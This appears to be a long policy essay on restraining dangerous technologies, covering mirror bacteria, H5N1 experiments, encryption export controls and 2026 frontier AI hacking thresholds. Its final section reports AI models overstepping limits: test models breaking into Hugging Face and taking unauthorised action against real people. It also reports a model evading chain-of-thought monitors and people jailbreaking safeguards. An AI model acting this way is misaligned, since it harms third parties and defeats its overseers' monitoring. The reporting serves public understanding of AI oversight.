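Molecules in living things recognise each other by shape, so handedness matters. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In a mirror bacterium, every one of these molecules would be reversed. The bacterium would work normally on its own, but ordinary life would have trouble interacting with it. Evolution cannot produce one from existing bacteria, because it works in small steps and all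 the molecules would have to flip at once.

Immune systems might fail against a mirror bacterium at several stages. Bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut. Immune cells normally recognise and kill them, but might not recognise a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules. Human immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. A mirror bacterium that multiplied unchecked inside the body could kill its host. Plants and insects seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists have studied their immune systems less.

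Outside the body, viruses called phages infect ordinary bacteria, and larger microbes eat them. A phage could not infect a mirror bacterium, because the bacterium's machinery could not use the phage's genes. Many predators might be unable to digest it.

A mirror bacterium would also have trouble finding food, since most sugars and proteins in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients have no handedness, though, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judge in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that there are enough of these for common kinds of bacteria to grow in many environments, including inside animals. Much of the danger depends on this judgement being right, because otherwise a mirror bacterium that escaped might starve.

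### The warning of December 2024

Adamala and 37 other scientists published their warning in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Two signatories write in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. This makes the warning more credible than one from people with nothing to give up, but the signatories acknowledge that their analysis is still uncertain.

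They cannot rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The technical report, as quoted by the journalist Hanks, adds that releasing mirror phages to fight the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the plants and animals in the wild.

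Adamala and colleagues ask governments and funders not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They would also stop two steps toward such bacteria, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins from which someone could build a cell. They want governments to consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA.

They want no new restrictions on other work with mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body as drugs because natural enzymes break them down slowly. They also think most research on synthetic cells of normal handedness should continue, along with studies of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules. They see little benefit in a living mirror bacterium, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

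The scientists at Asilomar accepted weakened bacteria as a safeguard, but Adamala and colleagues reject that safeguard for mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that depended on an artificial nutrient might evolve to live without it, and another laboratory could deliberately remove that dependence. With recombinant DNA, scientists could also start with the safer experiments and relax the rules as results came in. Researchers can test mirror proteins on immune cells, but no small, reversible experiment would show how a mirror bacterium would behave outside the laboratory.

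### Assessments and doubts since the warning

The group planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another conference in September 2026, and its organisers review the official responses in the Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In July, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But there is no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions don't cover private funding.

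John Glass, one of the signatories, says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). There is less agreement about how large the danger is. Michael Kay, another signatory, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that scientists don't have enough information for a definitive estimate. According to KZ24, a Russian-language news site, British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. But James Smith, who signed the warning and directs a fund for discussions of mirror biology, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a mirror bacterium needs only to grow to cause harm, since ordinary germs need special tools largely because the body fights back.

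Smith's reply is strong if the immune response is nearly absent. But if even a slow response controls a bacterium that is short of food, the doubters could be right about healthy people, though perhaps not about other species.

The harder dispute is about where research should stop. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs more cheaply than chemists can, but a mirror cell would need one too. The Singapore organisers report no consensus on how far short of a living mirror cell a ban should begin, and they suggest increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to one.

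In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell called SpudCell that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. The cell has normal handedness, so the work falls within the research that the signatories wanted to continue. But it also brings scientists closer to being able to try the same thing with mirror parts.

### The influenza experiments

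Asilomar and the mirror life warning were both about things nobody had yet made. In late 2011 the world learned that two groups had already altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. (Mild cases probably went uncounted, so the true share may have been lower.)

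An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work, which ended up lasting about a year. By March the board had changed its mind and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that summer. The researchers resumed work in 2013 in countries that had settled on safety rules.

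Supporters of the experiments said that they would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that a wild virus might become contagious by some other route, and that animal monitoring was too slow for the information to be useful. The two sides differed even more about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, who later signed the mirror life warning, estimated from past accident rates that one laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance would be roughly 1% to 10%. Fouchier took account of the extra precautions in his own laboratory and put the chance at less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times higher.

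When experts disagree by that much, their colleagues cannot easily agree on a rule. Past accident rates may overstate the risk in the best laboratories, but Fouchier's figure is too low to believe because it allows almost no chance that his reasoning is mistaken.

Governments then took over from scientists in restricting this research. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews.

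### American policy since May 2025

People call such experiments gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. A broader American policy was due to start in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. Two days later NIH stopped considering new grants for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and in June it announced it would suspend existing ones, according to Reason (2025). The replacement policy was more than ten months late.

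The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that could cause significant harm to society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The first outcome on the list is making a germ more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to it.

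Research that merely might produce such an outcome counts as "potential" gain-of-function research, and an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. Purely computational work, including designing a new germ with software, is exempt unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the germ.

Suppose a team wants to know which changes in a virus would let it escape a new drug. Doctors need that information, but the team might create a resistant virus in the process. The policy bans the project if that risk is "substantial", but the project may go to review if the outcome is only a possibility, meaning a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no number for either. A researcher or institution that violates it can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. The members of ASM, the American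 microbiologists' society, have an interest in that funding, but ASM (2026) is right to call the distinction ambiguous. It also warns that broad definitions with heavy penalties will hold back work on infectious disease.

Critics of the research are happier with the policy. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes its ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) and notes that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also likes the review of grey areas, because no list of forbidden experiments could anticipate every dangerous one.

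The policy still relies heavily on scientists' honesty. Researchers judge their own proposals first, and their institutions certify those judgments. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say pose no problem. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous, the researcher has to stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers can also face penalties for failing to recognise the danger, which gives them a reason to look carefully.

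Private research is mostly outside federal control. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, although the law does regulate possession of certain listed germs and toxins. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to report dangerous research funded by others. It only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

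Funding agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, *Immediate*, showed no such guidance from NIH and listed the potentially dangerous projects as still paused.

### When voluntary restraint holds

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
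| Groups able to do it | Few, but soon hundreds | Few | None yet |
| Rewards | Large, and soon commercial | Grants, publications, perhaps better warning of pandemics | Little beyond being first |
| Stage | Technique about a year old | Experiments already done | Probably a decade or more away |
| Line | Two named kinds of experiment | Disputed | Clear at the living cell, disputed before it |
| Outcome | Pause until rules were ready | Pause for a year, then work resumed | Some researchers dropped the goal |

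Restraint is easier when few groups can do the work, because they can talk to each other and notice who is missing. Human embryo editing, by contrast, uses a cheap technique that many laboratories have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, although scientists widely agreed that it was too early to try. But the influenza researchers were also a small group, and their pause did not become permanent. They had built careers on the work and didn't accept that it was too dangerous.

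The prospect of profit can weaken even a rule that most people support. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory, competing with others to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier. Mirror bacteria currently offer no such profit, since drug companies want mirror molecules rather than the organism. This makes the proposal a much easier version of the relinquishment that Bill Joy called for, in which scientists would give up whole fields of knowledge rather than one product.

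Recombinant DNA also shows that restraint can hold despite large rewards, at least for a while, if it begins early. Researchers had not yet invested much in the experiments, and they expected to resume them soon. Adamala and colleagues are asking for a limit with no planned end, which is harder. That limit is still untested because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet.

Cost will not always limit the work to a few groups. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating mirror bacteria would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Assuming, for illustration, that the cost halved every two years, it would fall to about $16 million after ten years and half a million after twenty. A professional norm might restrain the few institutions that could spend half a billion dollars, but it would be much less reliable at restraining everyone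 who could spend half a million.

A recognisable line helps outsiders as well as scientists. A living mirror cell would be unmistakable, but by then it would be too late. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases, which would give earlier warning. Few laboratories have a reason to buy large amounts of mirror DNA components, so a supplier could question an unusual order without investigating thousands of ordinary customers.

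## Encryption: export controls on software

Once someone posts software online, no supplier can question unusual orders before shipping them, as suppliers of mirror DNA parts can. The US government still spent about 25 years trying to limit the spread of encryption. It put strong encryption software on the same export list as tanks and missiles, but largely gave up in 2000.

### Why the agencies were afraid

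Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient needed the same key and had to exchange it safely beforehand, which was easier for armies and embassies than for shops and their customers. Academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, in which the recipient publishes one key for scrambling messages and keeps another secret for reading them. This let strangers exchange secrets without meeting, so a customer could send a credit card number to a website.

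The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that encryption would stop it from reading them. The Ninth Circuit appeal court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official who named foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers among those who could use encryption to hide their communications. In a 1996 memorandum, the White House also named international criminal organisations, but conceded that encryption protected privacy and was an important market for American companies.

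The NSA first focused on researchers. Vermeer writes that it tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding their work. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee also warned an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the agency started talking openly to academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls. The agreement broke down over the next two decades, as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of the decisions.

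### Licences, PGP and the Clipper chip

A company needed a licence from the State Department to sell strong encryption abroad. According to the National Research Council, products with 40-bit keys generally qualified for looser controls under the Commerce Department, so 40 bits became the usual key length in exported software.

Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. By then anyone overseas who wanted PGP could get it. The rules covered program code on a disk but not on paper. MIT Press printed the PGP code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages of a newer version and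 rebuilt the program.

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to give people strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Its Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a second key, which the police could use with legal authority. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone to which the US government held a key, and American criminals could use other encryption.

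The chip also had a flaw. Each call carried a block of data that identified the spare key the police needed, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a computer could generate random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 tries on average, or less than an hour. The user then had strong encryption that the police could not break. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip.

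The administration brought the idea back in 1996 as "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the spare keys. Companies could now export 56-bit software on certain conditions, chiefly a promise to build key recovery into later products (The New York Times, 1997). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, attacked the plan in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) as a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards.

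### The arithmetic of key length

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one after another, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so finding it takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work.

RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) announced that he had broken the 40-bit key in under three and a half hours. He was a graduate student at Berkeley and used about 250 idle university computers, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, trying every 40-bit key would have taken 11 hours, and trying every 56-bit key 82 years.

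Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* collects figures showing that other contestants were much faster. The last column gives the time needed to try half the keys at each contestant's average speed. DES, the Data Encryption Standard, was the US government's own cipher for unclassified data.

| Key broken | Equipment | Time taken | Time with average luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit, January 1997 | About 250 university computers | 3.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
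| 48-bit, early 1997 | Up to 5,000 computers at once | 13 days | 11 days |
| 56-bit DES, 1997 | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | About 90 days |
| 56-bit DES, early 1998 | Volunteers' computers across the internet | 39 days | 22 days |
| 56-bit DES, July 1998 | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 4.7 days |
| 56-bit DES, January 1999 | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 2 days |

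The machine that broke DES in July 1998 did the most political damage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built it in less than a year for under $250,000. American officials had claimed that breaking DES would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. EFF published the design only as a printed book because posting it online might have been a crime. Experts had expected such a machine for two decades. Clayton notes that in 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman sketched a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day.

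How long a key should be depends partly on how long the secret has to last. In 1997, volunteers took about 250 days to break a 56-bit key of another kind. The New York Times suggested that such a key was strong enough for a company hiding its earnings for a day, but that the formula for Coca-Cola needed something stronger. By January 1999, a 56-bit key might not have kept even the earnings secret for a day.

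Longer keys add almost no work for the user. EFF's machine would have needed about six seconds, on average, to find a 40-bit key of the same type, while a billion such machines would need about 60 billion years to find a 128-bit key. Few technologies favour the defender so heavily. By keeping exported keys short, the government took that advantage away from everyone who used the exported software, which exposed them to thieves as well as to its own agencies. In 1995 a single person in France broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, according to the announcement *SSL challenge -- broken*. The American bank Wells Fargo had just begun to let customers manage their accounts through that browser.

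### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a munitions licence for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a piece of data to a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. Snuffle did so in under four printed pages. He left out the hash function, so the code could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

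In 1996 the government moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, wrote that the software would still be controlled because of what it did, "rather than because of any possible informational value". The Ninth Circuit rejected that distinction in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules therefore made scientists get permission before they could speak. Officials could refuse permission whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline once a case reached the president, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

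Bernstein's victory did not remain a precedent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, then dismissed the appeal in April 2000 because the government had changed the rules. A federal judge in Washington had earlier sided with the government in a similar case. But another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision stands.

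The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online if they emailed the bureau its web address. Exporters still needed a licence for many sales to foreign governments, and the United States kept its restrictions on seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Diffie and the policy researcher Susan Landau write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that industry saw the new rules as a victory.

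### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Programmers had built the short export keys into internet standards so that American software could connect to its exported versions, and many servers still accepted them after the law no longer required it. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker who could intercept a connection could trick some browsers and servers into using a 512-bit "export" public key. (Public keys are longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every key.) Factoring such a number in 1999 took 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer more than five months. By 2015 anyone could do it within hours on rented computers for about $100. Roughly a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's, were vulnerable.

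Vermeer also links the practice to a flaw revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a European radio standard that police forces and other emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers, designed for easy export, appeared to have an 80-bit key but had only 32 bits of strength, so breaking it took about 281 trillion times less work than a buyer would have expected. Most of the people put at risk by the browser and radio flaws were ordinary users who had never heard of the export rules. The damage is hard to measure because there are no publicly confirmed thefts through the browser flaw and nobody knows how often anyone exploited the radio flaw.

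### Why the controls failed

Export controls could not stop anyone determined to get the software, because it could be copied. Copying a program also leaves the original untouched, so the loss may go unnoticed, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stockpile. A single leak is permanent. If 1,000 people hold a secret file and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. PGP was never secret, so the government was trying to control software that thousands of people already had.

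Foreign companies could also write their own encryption software. According to a count that EFF cites, 281 foreign products and 466 American ones used DES in late 1997. Schneier (1999) writes in *International Cryptography* that officials first argued that no encryption products existed outside the United States and then, when studies found hundreds, that the foreign products were no good. Clinton kept the controls even where comparable foreign products existed, and said that courts could not examine the matter without exposing classified information.

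Commercial pressure probably did most to end the controls. PGP had been abroad for more than eight years when the government gave in, and Bernstein's win was still under review. Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, recommended promoting the widespread use of encryption. In the January 2000 rules, the Bureau of Export Administration promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members. That October, it loosened controls on exports to the EU and eight other countries.

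Vermeer thinks the export controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though motivated users could still get it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and an agency that monitors a lot of traffic benefits if most of it is weakly protected. This helps explain why officials defended the controls for years after PGP had made them useless against a careful criminal.

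### Was control a bad idea or just impractical?

The disaster officials had warned of did not happen. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that police and intelligence agencies expected commercial encryption to deprive them of sources. Even after the 2001 attacks, Congress did not restore the old controls. Encryption has since kept the police from reading some suspects' phones and messages, which is a real loss, but agencies also found other ways in, such as hacking the devices at either end. Vermeer adds that the US government tried to put secret weaknesses into encryption standards, which damaged public trust in the NSA.

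We can learn a good deal from this outcome about whether governments can control published software, but very little about whether they should want to control more dangerous software. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and it helps a murderer only by hiding what he says. The agencies feared losing information, and nobody thought that PGP itself could kill millions of people. An open-weight AI model is as easy to copy as PGP, and so would be a program that designed pandemic viruses. Such a program would be dangerous even if governments could not stop people from copying it.

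The legal defeat might not carry over either. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a government may block publication in rare cases of direct and immediate danger to national security, and noted that officials had not claimed this was one. The judges also gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In 1979 another American court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so the ruling did not keep the information secret for long. Readers of the article would still have needed plutonium to build a bomb, whereas anyone with a home computer could run PGP.

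## Frontier AI in 2026: capability thresholds and restricted access

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more control over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, than the US government ever had over encryption software. This is because most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, whereas anyone with a copy of the encryption program PGP could run it without asking its author.

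It is harder to know what to control in a frontier model than in an enrichment plant, which has one dangerous product. A frontier model improves at many things at once and may become dangerous in one field years before another. Companies therefore write capability thresholds, which describe specific dangerous abilities and the protections a model needs once it has them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking.

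### How Astra reached the "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a capable enough model could do damage from inside the laboratory.

A model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

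- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break in.
- It can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

The first public warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

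Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks for exploits of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model may have read about these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but broke in using a different one it remembered from the public record. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

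OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and watched without offering advice. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It took control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

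Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But according to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results can all be true because the testers used different targets, but they still leave a lot of room for judgement. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems without saying how many, and OpenAI's experts had tried one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which caused some delay. Another company could have called the model High based on the same results, and no regulator had to approve the decision either way.

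### Who gets the dangerous abilities

All paying customers can now use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but they don't all get the same abilities. The public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Vetted security professionals can apply to the Daybreak programme, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for work that resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it.

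Defenders need some attacking skills, because writing an exploit is often the only way to prove that a flaw matters. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits, and Astra with Blue access completed 92%. For mock attacks on a client's systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9% with Blue access. But Astra with Blue access completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model offered in the Red tier, responded to 95% of advanced requests.

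In November OpenAI added a stronger model to the Red tier. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the model is also rated Critical and that, at first, only selected customers can use it, by default from networks OpenAI has approved. In an early trial it found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them. Similarly, Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic sorts security customers into three tiers.

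To enforce these limits, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs other programs that watch the conversation and block dangerous answers, and applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. OpenAI reports that on a test of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times against a 91.5% refusal rate would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. If a second layer blocked 95% of the answers that got through the first, the chance would fall to about 8%, but it would rise to 57% after 200 attempts. The company therefore also has to detect and ban people who keep trying. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once often works again, but one forbidden answer is rarely enough for a serious attack.

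A company that restricts access in this way does much the same job as a DNA supplier and makes the same two kinds of mistake. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Blue access put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Encryption export controls similarly weakened the protection of people who obeyed the law. But OpenAI can widen access for a particular hospital or bank within days, and has been doing so since August.

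### When nobody asked for the attack

Vetting customers does not protect against a model that attacks on its own initiative. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI had lost control of the models in the ordinary sense, but this was far from the irreversible loss for which Bengio and colleagues reserve the term. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

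Testers often switch off some safeguards to find out what dangerous things a model can do without them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an accident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents with access to the open internet had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. Unlike inspecting a uranium plant, measuring a threshold can therefore cause some of the harm that the threshold is supposed to prevent.

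OpenAI used the hardest tasks from its July test to build a new one, which gives a model a very difficult assignment and deliberately leaves nearby systems easy to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On a version built for the November launch, Riley reports, GPT-6 Cyber broke the rules in 0.07% of runs and its predecessor in 5.51%. Adding safety instructions reduced GPT-6 Cyber's rate to zero. Even a rate of 0.07% would mean 70 violations in 100,000 equally tempting tasks, though most real work is less tempting.

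But on 28 September AISI announced that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that has learned to avoid one kind of trap can still fall into another. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI had revised the model's system card to explain how the trap related to its training, and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

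The last defence is to monitor the model while it works. OpenAI runs software that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so some damage may happen before it stops a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It is reassuring that testers had to tell it to do this, but the monitor is meant for cases where the model misbehaves without being told to.

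### Measuring hackers that are not human

Developers have an interest in how their own tests turn out, so AISI's results carry extra weight. AISI uses two kinds of test. The simpler kind gives a model a single problem, such as finding one flaw, and AISI sorts these problems by difficulty. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level problems on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The next two models scored 52.4% and 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

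AISI also builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine individual hacking skills into a full attack. These are simulated networks of several computers where a model must complete many steps in sequence, from getting in to reaching a final target. Because a single run depends partly on luck, AISI averages the results of many. For several models, it used 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) and five of up to 100 million. Mythos Preview and then GPT-5.5 completed an entire simulated attack on a network.

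Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and was never properly tested against the industrial equipment. AISI also found that models kept making progress when it let them use more tokens, so a failure may only mean that the token limit was too low. The results could also overstate the model's abilities, since the simulated networks had no security staff trying to remove the intruder.

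AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's estimates of how fast that length grows. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, the estimate was every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, and the two models above then beat that trend too. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a faster trend. Either way, the company could judge a threshold to be years away in one annual review and have passed it by the next.

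### Biology: two companies, two thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn strikingly similar lines for biological and chemical weapons, under different names.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps a novice who is pursuing a known pathogen | Critical: helps an expert who is pursuing a novel one |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon | CB-2: significantly helps expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

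A model past CB-1 raises N, the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. A model past CB-2 might leave N almost unchanged, because few people can assemble a team of experts, but it greatly increases the most harm those few could do. A company can deal with novices by refusing a fairly well-defined list of topics, but an expert looking for something new asks questions that resemble ordinary research, so the company has to know who the customer is.

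Both companies protect their strongest models as if they had crossed the lower threshold, but by autumn 2026 neither had announced that a model had crossed the upper one. Anthropic came close in June, when it acknowledged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of the upper threshold, CB-2. This threshold also depends on words like "significantly", and the company that set it decides whether a model has crossed it.

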